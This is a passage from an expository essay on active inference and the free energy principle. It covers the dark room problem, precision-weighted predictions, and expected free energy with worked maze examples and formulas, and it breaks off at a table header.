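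Suppose that every moment in the room brings the same observation, "dark and quiet". A cave animal whose model gives that observation a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of only 0.01 at each moment. An animal that expects a stimulating environment, and gives "dark and quiet" a probability of 0.01, has a surprisal of 4.61 and should leave. Real cave-dwellers do stay in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* adds that some of the relevant expectations may be innate, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar. More recently, Peter Godfrey-Smith repeated the objection in a book, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* again replied that surprise is always relative to a model.

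This reply works only if the animal goes on being surprised. Suppose its probability of 0.01 rests on the equivalent of 100 earlier moments, one of which was dark and quiet. If the animal keeps counting, then after 100 moments in the room the probability rises to 101/200, or 0.505, and the surprisal falls to 0.68. After 900 moments the surprisal is 0.10. An animal that learns normally would get used to the room, unless something stops the evidence from changing its expectations.

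Appealing to hunger doesn't obviously solve the dark room problem. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that the problem is serious and that solutions based on predictive coding are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In a passage that Sun and Firestone (2020) quote in *The Dark Room Problem*, Klein points out that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Someone lying in the room could predict their hunger perfectly well, since it would get steadily worse until they died.

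Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), propose another answer to the dark room objection. Leaving the room raises prediction error for a while, but the agent learns about the world and so reduces error later, which gives it a reason to explore. It is less clear that this explains every case. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-desired trip, with little time left to use anything learned from it.

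### Can a prediction be unrevisable?

The remaining option is to make the crucial predictions immune to evidence, and this idea could become a general theory of motivation. Philosophers usually take a motivational state to be one that can initiate, guide and control action. A prediction that evidence can't revise seems able to do all of this. It starts an action by creating an error, and the remaining error shows how far the agent still has to go. If something knocks the agent off course, the error grows and prompts a correction.

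It is hard to say which predictions are unrevisable. Sun and Firestone, following Klein, consider "I drink water when I'm thirsty". People don't drink when they learn that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike, so they seem to have revised this prediction. Adding an exception for every such case is hard to defend, because nobody is born knowing about religious fasts and a prediction with enough exceptions just describes what the person does.

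In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark answer that stubbornness comes in degrees. Some bodily predictions start with high precision, while others gain it through repetition or from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations are temporarily more precise than the predictions about food. This accounts for the hunger striker, but the theorist now needs a way to find out how precise each prediction is before seeing what the person does.

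Without such a way, the theory can fit too many different behaviours. In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton illustrates this with four robot cameras at a football match, each with a pink blob in the corner of its picture. The first expects solid objects, so it moves about to sharpen the blob's edge and crashes into a barrier. The second expects images made of blobs and stays put. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four minimise surprise. Friston replies that evolution would select the camera whose model has the lowest average free energy. Clark objects that one must first specify the cameras' job and the averaging period.

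Sun and Firestone compare the problem to an old dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky pointed to activities that nobody rewards, such as talking to oneself. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. To Chomsky, this made the theory either false or trivially true. Sun and Firestone have the same worry about the prediction "I don't stay in dark rooms", because a theorist could just as easily explain dancing by a prediction that one won't keep still.

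Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that ordinary explanations can be just as circular, as when someone says that people give to charity because they want to act charitably. That is true, but both explanations are still circular. The theory is easier to defend for body temperature or blood sugar, because physiology gives independent evidence of the "predicted" value.

### What a stubborn prediction hides

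Even a prediction with a well-established value causes trouble when it is stubborn. Suppose that a body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees with a precision of 9, and its sensors report 35 degrees with a precision of 1. These precisions correspond to standard deviations of a third of a degree and one degree. If all the uncertainties follow bell curves, free energy is, apart from a constant, a sum of squared errors weighted by precision:

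$$F = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 9\,(\mu - 37)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1\,(35 - \mu)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the body's estimate of its own temperature. The estimate that minimizes $F$ is the weighted average, (9 × 37 + 1 × 35) / 10 = 36.8, at which $F$ is 1.8. Changing the estimate can't reduce $F$ any further. To bring $F$ to zero, the body has to warm up until its sensors read 37.

If the two precisions are accurate, 36.8 is the best available estimate, because a poor thermometer shouldn't outweigh good knowledge of what is normal. But suppose the sensors are right and the body is at 35. The next table shows what happens as the prediction gets firmer.

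| Precision of the prediction | Estimated temperature | Mismatch with the sensors | Shortfall according to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 36.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 36.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

A firmer prediction strengthens a reflex that responds to the mismatch, like the one that moves the arm. But the mismatch is also the body's error in estimating its own temperature. Any response that depends on the estimate, such as a decision to look for shelter, would be based on a shortfall of 0.2 degrees when the real one is 2. A prediction firm enough to drive action thus makes the body underestimate the deficit that the action should correct. The car's agent missed the wind for the same reason.

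If goals are literally predictions, the consequences for perception are odd. On most versions of the theory, a person perceives the content of the brain's best current hypothesis. People would then act because they hallucinate the goal and so move towards it, a point Klein credits to a colleague in *What do predictive coders want?* Klein calls this absurd and suggests that the brain would do better to predict actions, which would let it represent both the problem and its progress accurately.

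Acting on errors can also be slow. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, observes that an animal facing a lion can't wait long for a good answer. If the error signal indicates only that a guess was wrong, the brain needs many guesses to find out what is there, like a parent offering one food after another to a fussy toddler. If the signal is detailed enough to identify the lion at once, the brain could have sent a description of the lion instead. Klein accepts that prediction is sometimes the better option, for instance in controlling movement, where it can save time.

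### Turning down the senses

For movement, the proposed remedy is to lower the precision of the senses briefly, so that a prediction of ordinary precision can outweigh them. Suppose the pencil is 30 cm from the hand, and the brain predicts with a precision of 1 that the hand is already there. If the senses report with a precision of 9 that the hand hasn't moved, the estimated position is (1 × 30 + 9 × 0) / 10 = 3 cm, which leaves the reflex an error of only 3 cm to correct. If sensory precision falls to 1/9, the estimate is 27 cm and so is the error. Sensory precision can rise again once the movement is over, so the brain is badly wrong about the hand's position only around the time of the movement.

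In the formula for free energy, the same sensory precision weights both the error that changes the estimate and the error that drives action. The remedy of lowering it from 9 to 1/9 would therefore also cut the weighted push on the muscle from 9 × 3 = 27 to 1/9 × 27 = 3, when the arm needs a strong push to move. The brain must turn down the errors that travel up to it while keeping a high weight on those that excite the muscle. Wiese draws this distinction in a note and adds that the brain has to turn down both kinds when a person watches somebody else move, or the person would copy the movement.

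Wiese concludes that if active inference is right about movement, action depends on systematic misrepresentation. On that account, the brain must underestimate the precision of its senses just before a movement, because an accurate estimate would prevent the movement.

The main evidence comes from people's poor sense of their own force. In a 2003 experiment by Shergill and colleagues, participants tried to reproduce a reference force. They pressed too hard when they used their fingers directly and did better with a joystick that controlled a robot. This would happen if the brain turned down the senses during movement, because people would have to press harder to feel sure they had matched the force. People with schizophrenia make less of this mistake, which active inference explains by proposing that their brains make the prediction firmer instead. With two settings to adjust, the theory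 can fit either result, so the experiment is a weaker test than it first seems. But a simulation by Brown and colleagues adds a further result, in which an agent whose sensory precision stayed high wrongly inferred that an outside force was pushing back. They liken this to a delusion.

A rival theory holds that the brain predicts the effects of its own motor commands, and that sensations feel weaker when they are predictable. Wiese objects that movement also dulls touches applied by an experimenter, which the brain can't predict from those commands. Experiments on tickling are less clear. In 1999, Blakemore and colleagues found that people could tickle themselves better when a robot delayed or disturbed their movements, as the rival theory predicts. Van Doorn and colleagues (2015) used disturbances that participants didn't notice, and the effect disappeared. Wiese takes this as support for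 an explanation based on attention, which active inference equates with setting precision. But to explain the 1999 result, Wiese has to assume that the brain treated the robot as a separate outside cause, and grants that this may need more testing.

It is also debatable whether lowered precision misrepresents anything. It might just be a switch that blocks the senses during movement. Wiese replies that people can still feel the force of their own fingers, so the signal is weakened, not blocked. But turning down the volume of music also weakens a signal without blocking it, and that doesn't misrepresent the music.

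### Forecasts and goals

Wiese leaves open whether the prediction "my arm is moving" is a misrepresentation before the arm moves. The answer depends on the prediction's direction of fit, since only a belief would be wrong while the arm is still.

The body's prediction of 37 degrees has to serve as both a forecast, which should change in response to good evidence, and a goal, which should stay at 37. Averaging the prediction with the measured temperature produced 36.8, which is neither the actual temperature nor the target. A household thermostat avoids this problem by storing the reading and the setting separately, so it can use the full 2-degree gap to control the heating.

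Forecasts and goals can also conflict. Sun and Firestone describe someone who is going out for the evening, expects to drink too much, and so takes less cash and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions fulfilled themselves, this one would make the person drink too much. Similarly, people who expect a stock-market crash don't try to cause one. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precise proprioceptive predictions are especially suited to producing movement, and that the agent's model includes expectations about when to act and when to revise. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, describe a related answer, that the brain gives certain predictions priority. Something still has to select those predictions, and it can't be confidence in the ordinary sense, because the person may be very confident of drinking too much.

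We can't use optimism to identify which predictions are goals without first saying what the agent wants. Sun and Firestone imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily variable at its expected value. People would presumably still leave, perhaps because they also expect to see friends and go hiking. But an ascetic might expect a day of solitary meditation. Which prediction is optimistic depends on what the person making it wants.

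Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) distinguish versions of the theory that reduce desires to optimistic beliefs from versions that keep a separate, desire-like state. Later active inference can keep the two separate by giving the agent a distribution over preferred observations alongside its forecasts. The cold body can then believe that it is at 35 degrees and prefer 37, without having to revise either the belief or the preference to match the other.

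## Goals as prior preferences: expected free energy

From 2015, Friston's group built active inference around this separation of forecasts from preferences. In this section, a policy is a sequence of actions, and time is discrete. The agent gives each policy a score, called its *expected free energy*, based on how well the observations it forecasts under that policy match the ones it prefers, with a bonus for policies it would learn from.

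### The parts of the model

The agent's model consists of a few tables of probabilities. *Generalised free energy and active inference* (Parr and Friston, 2019) labels them as follows.

| Label | Contents | Example in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of each observation in each hidden state | How often the good arm yields food |
| B | Probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | Where each move leads |
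| C | Preferred probability of each observation (the prior preference) | Food high, shock low |
| D | Probability of each starting state | Even odds on which arm is good |
| E | Fixed prior over policies, which can represent habits | A bias towards turning left |

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* fills in these tables for a maze with two arms and a cue. The maze has four locations and two possible places for the reward, which makes eight states. The subject can make seven observations, so A has seven rows and eight columns. There is one B table for each of the four moves. The meanings of the letters vary between papers, and C is the most likely to mislead. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses a capital C for the prior over paths (roughly, policies) and a small c for the preferences.

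The preferences affect behaviour through the agent's beliefs about its own policies. Before it takes the evidence of its observations into account, the agent gives each policy $\pi$ the probability

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{\ln E(\pi) - G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{\ln E(\pi') - G(\pi')}}$$

where $G$ is the expected free energy, so a lower score makes a policy more probable. Researchers dispute whether inference alone justifies this step. In the version that van Oostrum and colleagues describe, which leaves out E, the agent draws a policy from this distribution, carries out its first action, throws the rest away and draws again at the next step.

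### Two ways to write the score

For one future step, the expected free energy of a policy is

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln C(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, q(s \mid \pi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q(o \mid \pi)$ is the agent's forecast of what it will observe. The first term is the expected surprisal of those observations under the preferences, and it is low when the policy leads to observations the agent prefers. Its negative is the *pragmatic value*. The second term subtracts the *epistemic value*, or expected information gain, which measures how much the agent expects the next observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. For a longer policy, the agent usually adds up the scores of the steps.

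The same quantity has another standard form:

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, C(o)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]$$

The first term is the *risk*, the divergence of the forecast from the preferences. The second is the *ambiguity*, the average entropy of the observations when the state is known. A policy has high ambiguity if it leads to places where observations are noisy, such as a road where fog hides the signs.

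Bayes' rule connects the two forms by making the ratio $q(s \mid o, \pi)/q(s \mid \pi)$ equal to $p(o \mid s)/q(o \mid \pi)$. Taking logarithms and averaging shows that the information gain equals the entropy of the forecast minus the ambiguity. A policy is therefore informative when its observations are hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the agent knew the hidden state. If we substitute this equation for the information gain into the first form, the entropy of the forecast combines with the log preferences to make the risk, and the remaining term is the ambiguity.

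An agent can learn about more than hidden states, so Friston and colleagues add one term for information about the entries of A and another for information about which of several models is correct. Their simulated agent has to look at coloured balls one at a time to find out which rule determines the correct answer, and the extra term favours looking at balls that would help distinguish between the candidate rules.

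### Whether to look first

Suppose an animal stands in the middle of a maze with two arms. One arm holds food and the other gives a shock, and the animal thinks the food is equally likely to be in either arm. It always sees a red or blue light. In one corner, the cue location, the colour reveals which arm has the food. Everywhere else the colour is random, as in the maze of van Oostrum and colleagues.

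The animal's preferred probabilities are 0.7 for food, 0.25 for a neutral outcome and 0.05 for a shock. It has no preference between the colours, so each has a preferred probability of 0.5. This adds ln 2 to the surprisal of every option, so we can leave it out.

If the animal stays in the middle, it gets a neutral outcome and learns nothing. If it enters an arm at random, the expected surprisal is 0.5 × 0.357 + 0.5 × 2.996 = 1.676, and the animal learns from the food or the shock which arm is which. Its belief moves from 0.5 to certainty, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.693. The cue gives the same information with a neutral outcome.

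| Option | Expected surprisal under the preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Enter an arm | 1.676 | 0.693 | 0.983 |
| Consult the cue | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If the animal has no habits, the scores of 1.39, 0.98 and 0.69 become choice probabilities of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44, so it is most likely to consult the cue. Here "enter an arm" counts as one option. If the modeller lists the left and right arms separately, the animal enters one of them half the time and consults the cue only a third of the time, although no score has changed.

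In the other form, staying has a risk of 1.386 and, because the colour of the light in the middle is random, an ambiguity of 0.693. Entering an arm has a risk of 0.983 and the same ambiguity. Visiting the cue has a risk of 1.386 and no ambiguity. All three totals are 0.693 higher than in the table because they include the colours, so the differences between the totals are unchanged.

The animal's choice depends on how the modeller encodes the flat preference over colours. If the modeller instead treated "neutral with red" and "neutral with blue" at the cue as two outcomes that share the 0.25, with 0.125 each, the cue's score would rise to 1.386. The animal would then prefer to enter an arm at random, avoiding the cue because the modeller had made each colour improbable.

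The arm and the cue give the same information, so the choice between them depends only on their outcomes. Once the animal is more than 61% sure of one arm, it does better to go straight there. If the cue's colour is right only 75% of the time, the information gain falls to 0.131 and the cue scores 1.26, which is worse than entering an arm.

Once a reliable cue has shown that the food is on the left, the scores depend only on the outcomes. The left arm now scores 0.36, the right arm 3.00 and staying 1.39. If these are the only options, the animal chooses them with probabilities of 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, which exactly match its preferences for food, shock and neutral. So one time in twenty, it enters the right arm even though it knows the shock is there. Modellers can make this less likely by multiplying the scores by a precision before turning them into probabilities. With a precision of 4,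 the animal goes left 98% of the time.

Removing either half of the score shows what that half contributes. If information gain is left out, staying and consulting the cue tie at 1.386, so the animal has no reason to look. If the animal instead prefers food, neutral and shock equally, entering an arm ties with consulting the cue, because the animal cares only about gaining information. Friston and colleagues therefore describe expected free energy as combining decision theory with the optimal design of experiments.

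They also argue that this distinguishes active inference from learning a fixed response to each situation. The animal in the middle of the maze should go to the cue if it doesn't yet know where the food is, and to the arm with the food once it does, though the middle looks the same both times. They conclude that "one cannot learn to be curious". This conclusion holds for an agent that maps current observations to actions. But Rosas and colleagues note that one can treat the agent's belief as the state, and the animal's belief changes between the two visits. A reinforcement learner that stored a value for each belief could learn to go to the cue first.

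### Rewriting reward as preference

Apart from the information gain, the score is reward in another notation. Suppose a theorist turns the return $R(o)$ of each outcome into a preference with the exponential recipe used earlier for the rat, now scaled by $\beta$:

$$C(o) = \frac{e^{\beta R(o)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{o'} e^{\beta R(o')}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number. Taking the logarithm gives $\ln C(o) = \beta R(o) - \ln Z$. Averaging over the forecast then gives

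$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\ln C(o)\big] = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}\big[R(o)\big] - \ln Z$$

Rosas and colleagues derive this for whole trajectories. The constant $\ln Z$ is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest pragmatic value also has the highest expected return.

We can also run the derivation backwards, from preferences to returns. If $\beta$ is 1 and a neutral outcome is worth 0, the animal's preferences imply returns of ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 for food and ln(0.05/0.25) = −1.61 for a shock. Entering an arm at random then has an expected return of −0.29, which is why it looked worse than staying before we counted the information.

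In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by 3 never changes which policy earns the most. Tripling $\beta$ can change which policy the agent prefers here, because it triples the differences in pragmatic value and leaves the information gain unchanged. The agent then gives less weight to information relative to reward. When $\beta$ rises above about 2.4, the animal prefers staying in the middle to entering an arm at random. Choosing a preference distribution therefore also sets how much expected reward the agent will give up for a given amount of information.

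Even a very large $\beta$ doesn't always make active inference match the best reward-seeking policy. Rosas and colleagues report a 2023 result by Da Costa and colleagues for problems in which the agent sees the state and knows how its actions change it. In the limit of large $\beta$, the standard scheme is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further, because it compares fixed sequences of actions that can't adapt to what the agent sees along the way. A later version, *sophisticated inference*, evaluates expected free energy recursively, based on what the agent would believe and do after each possible observation. It is optimal over any finite number of steps.

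### Preferences, rewards, set points and forecasts

Unlike a *set point*, the single target value in a thermostat, a preference distribution ranks every outcome and determines how much each deviation adds to surprisal. Two bodies might both prefer 37 degrees most, one with a precision of 9 and the other with a precision of 1. A reading of 36 adds 4.5 to the surprisal for the first body and 0.5 for the second. A distribution so narrow that nearly all its probability lies on one value approximates a set point.

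A *forecast* changes with the evidence. Before the animal consults the cue, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to food being in the left arm, and afterwards it assigns 1 or 0. Its preference for food stays at 0.7.

The preference still behaves like a forecast in one respect, because risk is lowest when the predicted observations match the whole distribution. Suppose the animal can take food from an open dish or open a box with unknown contents. The box matches the preferred distribution, with a probability of 0.7 for food, 0.25 for nothing and 0.05 for a shock. The dish scores 0.357. The box has an expected surprisal of 0.746, but opening it reveals its contents. Subtracting that information gain, also 0.746, gives the box a score of 0. The animal opens the box 59% of the time.

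An agent that maximised expected reward would always take the dish. Curiosity would be a sensible reason to open the box if the animal could use what it learned. But if the box is refilled at random each time, opening one box gives no information about the next, and the animal still keeps opening boxes. Doubling $\beta$ makes the dish score better, 0.12 against 0.16. In practice, a preference differs from a *reward* because making the best outcome more certain always improves a reward, while a mixture of outcomes may satisfy a preference distribution.

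### Goals as priors or as likelihoods

Planning as inference encodes the goal through an optimality variable, as a likelihood: the probability of success given a state and action. Active inference encodes the goal as a prior over observations, which the agent holds before inferring what state would produce them. Millidge and colleagues write both theories in the same notation to see what difference this makes.

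By Bayes' rule, a likelihood $p(o \mid s)$ is the prior $p(o)$ multiplied by $p(s \mid o)/p(s)$. The average logarithm of that ratio is an information gain. Active inference therefore rewards information because it encodes the goal in the prior over observations, whereas planning as inference encodes it in the likelihood and has no such reward. Millidge and colleagues confirm this by moving an active inference agent's preferences into the likelihood. The information gain disappears, and the agent's objective becomes that of planning as inference when the agent can see the state.

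For fixed sequences of actions, with the world's dynamics held fixed, their version of planning as inference minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\big] + \text{ambiguity}$$

Active inference does have an ambiguity term, although they list it as lacking one. The pragmatic-plus-epistemic form doesn't show the term separately because it is part of the information gain, but the other standard form does. If the reward equals the log preference, the two objectives differ only by the entropy of the predicted observations. Both agents avoid places where observations are noisy, but only the active inference agent is also drawn to observations that it can't yet predict.

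We can see the effect in the maze by switching the light off everywhere except at the cue, so that no location is ambiguous. The planning-as-inference agent then scores staying and consulting the cue equally, at 1.386, so it has no reason to prefer the cue. The active inference agent still scores the cue 0.693 lower than staying.

This advantage depends on how far ahead the other agent plans. A planner that can choose its second move after seeing the colour goes to the cue without any bonus for information, just as the rat did better at the fork with the light. The bonus helps agents more if they plan only a short way ahead or compare fixed sequences of moves.

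In planning as inference, an agent explores only at random, because of its entropy term, and only when it infers rules for action instead of fixed sequences. It may reach the cue by chance, but it isn't looking for it. Millidge and colleagues note that random exploration can make learning more stable and help an agent learn offline. When their active inference agent infers rules, it also has a term that keeps its actions close to a prior, so it can explore both at random and in search of information.

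In their account, active inference trades model accuracy for curiosity, because the distribution over observations has to serve as both forecast and goal. Whether the model really becomes less accurate depends on the version of active inference. In the version of van Oostrum and colleagues, C is outside the generative model, so the animal's forecast for an arm stays at 0.5 however much it prefers food. In the standard scheme that Parr and Friston describe, the preferences enter only through the prior over policies. But Parr and Friston also propose a *generalised free energy*, which treats future observations as hidden variables and puts C in the model as a prior over them, so the agent's beliefs about the future lean towards its preferences. They defend this optimism by arguing that nobody would shop for ingredients without believing that dinner would follow.

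The shopper in the example only needs to believe that dinner will follow if they buy the ingredients, and an unbiased forecast for each policy already contains that belief. Parr and Friston find that the formula for choosing policies has the same form in both schemes, though the quantities that go into it differ. A modeller who wants accurate forecasts can therefore use active inference without the optimism.

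### Hard, soft and shaped goals

In most models the designer has to choose C, though some agents learn it. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested how much this choice matters. Their agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn where each move led. Each agent compared all 256 possible four-move sequences, only six of which reached the goal.

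Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences in two ways. A *hard* goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spread it according to distance from the target. With *goal shaping*, the agent had a different preference distribution for each time step, which marked out a route; without it, the agent had the same distribution throughout. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

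| Preferences | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft, unshaped | Slower still, with a sharp drop near episode 50; on the goal square 15% of the time |
| Hard, unshaped | Slower still, with a smaller drop near episode 50; on the goal square 14.2% of the time |

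An agent could be on the goal square only at the last of the five time steps, so the figures in the last two rows cannot exceed 20%. After the drop, at least 60% of the unshaped agents succeeded in most episodes. With only ten agents of each kind, the small difference between 15% and 14.2% is weak evidence that soft goals are better. The advantage of shaping is much clearer but unsurprising, since the designer had told those agents which way to go.

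The shaped agents learned less about the grid. They found one route and stayed on it, while the unshaped agents eventually discovered all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this.

The unshaped agents failed because of the risk term. Torresan and colleagues defined preferences over squares, so risk compared where the agent expected to be with where it preferred to be. When the preference is narrow, a vague expectation has a lower risk than a confident expectation of being on the wrong square. Suppose a hard goal gives the target square a probability of 0.92 and the other eight squares 0.01 each. An agent certain that it will be on a wrong square has a risk of 4.61, while an agent that gives every square a probability of 1/9 has a risk of 1.91.

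A familiar route to the goal passes through three wrong squares first, so its total risk is 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.9. An unfamiliar sequence of moves has a total risk of 4 × 1.91 = 7.6, so it ranks better even if it never gets near the goal. Hard, shaped preferences prevent this by making each square on the familiar route the target when the agent gets there, which reduces that route's total to about 0.3. Softer preferences reduce the problem by lowering the risk of passing through nearby squares.

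Two other parts of the design kept the unshaped agents from failing more often. The agents also scored each policy by its variational free energy, which was high for sequences whose results they could not predict. And they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the policies that recommended it, rather than following the single most probable policy, so the six successful routes together usually outweighed any one bad sequence.

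Torresan and colleagues interpret agents' tendency to favor unfamiliar policies as an extra drive to explore, since an agent that tries one learns where it leads. But this drive comes from the term that is supposed to represent the goal, and in their grid it sometimes led agents away from the goal.

They also compare their choices with those in reinforcement learning. Soft and hard goals correspond to frequent and sparse rewards, and goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate steps. In these experiments, specifying C took much the same work as designing a reward function, although active inference researchers often present the absence of a reward function as an advantage of the theory. The agents' success depended heavily on how well the designer specified C.

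## Does expected free energy follow from inference alone?

The last section gave a formula for expected free energy without deriving it. Active inference researchers usually present the formula as a consequence of something more basic, and Parr and Friston argue for this by *reductio ad absurdum*. An agent acts on its prior beliefs about its own policies (sequences of actions), and everything it does minimises free energy. If it believed it would choose policies with high free energy, it would act on that belief and so would no longer be an agent that minimises free energy. It must therefore believe it will choose policies with low free energy. Because future observations haven't arrived, it has to use the free energy it expects.

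Designers of reinforcement learning agents often add a bonus for exploring and have to decide how large to make it. If expected free energy follows from inference alone, an active inference agent would need no such bonus, because doing inference would already lead it to seek information.

### Extending free energy into the future

The argument needs a definition of free energy for observations that the agent has not yet made. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, require the definition to keep two properties of ordinary variational free energy. It should measure how far the agent's belief after an observation diverges from its generative model, and it should be an upper bound on surprisal. They propose the *free energy of the future*, which has both properties:

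$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o, s)\big]$$

Here $\tilde p(o,s)$ is a biased copy of the agent's model, in which the preferred observations are the probable ones. Expected free energy has almost the same form:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o, s)\big]$$

The belief before the observation has replaced the belief after it. The average difference between the logarithms of those two beliefs is the information gain, so

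$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - \text{information gain}$$

The maze example from the last section shows the effect. The animal could stay in the middle, guess an arm or consult a cue. As before, the scores leave out the constant for the colour of the light.

| Option | Free energy of the future | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
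| Enter an arm | 1.676 | 0.693 | 0.983 |
| Consult the cue | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

An animal that minimizes the free energy of the future has no reason to prefer the cue to staying put. It prefers the cue under expected free energy only because that quantity subtracts expected information gain.

Expected free energy also lacks the second property. When inference is exact, it is a lower bound on expected surprisal, so reducing it need not reduce expected surprisal. In the table, entering an arm has a lower expected free energy than staying but raises expected surprisal from 1.386 to 1.676, so choosing to enter doesn't follow from a principle of minimising surprisal.

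Millidge and colleagues go further and conclude that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. This depends on where the modeller puts the goal in the biased model. The table attaches the goal to the observations, so the animal is indifferent to information. If the modeller puts the goal in the likelihood instead, the free energy of the future includes the information gain as a penalty. The cue then scores 2.079 and staying scores 1.386, so the animal avoids finding out where the food is.

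Both versions allow curiosity as a means to an end. Suppose the animal has two moves, can leave an arm after entering it, and can choose its second move after seeing the result of the first. Consulting the cue and then going to the food has a total expected surprisal of 1.386 + 0.357 = 1.743. Guessing an arm and then going to the one with the food has a total of 2.033, and staying twice has a total of 2.772. An animal that only minimises surprisal therefore consults the cue first, if it plans ahead and can react to what it sees. But a preference for information that the animal will never use doesn't follow from minimising surprisal. Millidge and colleagues suspect that a principled account of exploration would need linked time steps and learning of this sort, which their one-step analysis leaves out.

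*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* also proposes a replacement, the *free energy of the expected future*, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. It becomes ordinary variational free energy once an observation arrives, so the same quantity can be used for both perception and planning. The paper predicts that agents using it will explore just as expected free energy agents do, because it contains the same information gain. But it also rewards noisy observations, so in the maze a light that flickers at random in the middle counts for as much as a cue that reveals where the food is. With preferences over observations, the new score equals the risk term from the last section, which is 0.983 for entering an arm and 1.386 for either staying in the middle or consulting the cue.

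### Treating the future as hidden

Parr and Friston had already noticed that if the agent applies only variational free energy to a policy, the future contributes just a penalty for beliefs that depart from the model's dynamics. That penalty does not depend on what the agent would observe, so it gives the agent no reason to go where the food is. The standard scheme fills this gap by adding the belief that the agent will minimise expected free energy.

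*Generalised free energy* makes the extra belief unnecessary by putting the preferences into the model as a prior over future observations. Once an observation arrives, it is no longer uncertain, and generalised free energy reduces to ordinary variational free energy, so the same quantity covers the past and the future.

The information-seeking term depends on one detail. For a future step, generalised free energy is

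$$\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}\big[\ln q(o \mid \pi) + \ln q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o, s \mid \pi)\big]$$

The average uses the joint distribution, in which observations depend on states. But the first two terms inside the bracket are written as if observations and states were independent. An ordinary free energy over two hidden variables would have $\ln q(o, s \mid \pi)$ in their place. On average, the two differ by the mutual information between observations and states, which is the expected information gain.

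Generalised free energy is thus an ordinary free energy minus the information gain, the same subtraction as before. Parr and Friston acknowledge this and trace the epistemic part of their formula to the mismatch between the joint distribution and the product. If they had assumed independence in the average too, they would have got a standard algorithm for models with missing data. Generalised free energy does unify perception and planning, but only because it already includes a reward for information.

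### Do the standard formulas agree?

Researchers write expected free energy in four ways and often treat them as interchangeable. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion, Bowman and colleagues tried to derive all four from a single definition. As the last section showed, risk over observations plus ambiguity equals the version with information gain and pragmatic value. The other two versions use preferences over hidden states. One adds ambiguity to the risk over states, and the other combines an expected energy with an entropy. These two are equal to each other but are an upper bound on the first two.

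The proof of the bound assumes that the agent's preferences share the likelihood of its model, meaning that the agent wants to see whatever its preferred states would normally produce. In the notation of the last section, this requires

$$C_o = A\,C_s$$

where $C_s$ holds the preferences over states, $C_o$ those over observations, and $A$ the probability of each observation in each state. The equation limits what an agent can coherently prefer to see.

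Suppose an animal has a food sensor that is right 90% of the time, whether or not food is there. If the animal gives probability $p$ to being where there is food, the probability of seeing food is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9. No preference over states can match a preference of 0.99 for seeing food, because that would require $p \approx 1.11$.

An animal with this preference can still act. If it uses only the formula for observations, it still heads for food, but its risk never falls below 0.144, however sure it is of the food. Champion and colleagues also stress that working implementations of active inference exist. Problems arise when a modeller wants preferences over both states and observations, or switches formulas and assumes that nothing has changed.

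Even coherent preferences can give different behaviour. Suppose the animal's preferences assign probability 0.95 to being where there is food, which implies a probability of 0.86 for seeing food. It can choose a place that certainly has food or one that has it half the time.

| Formula | Score for certain food | Score for even odds | Probability of choosing certain food |
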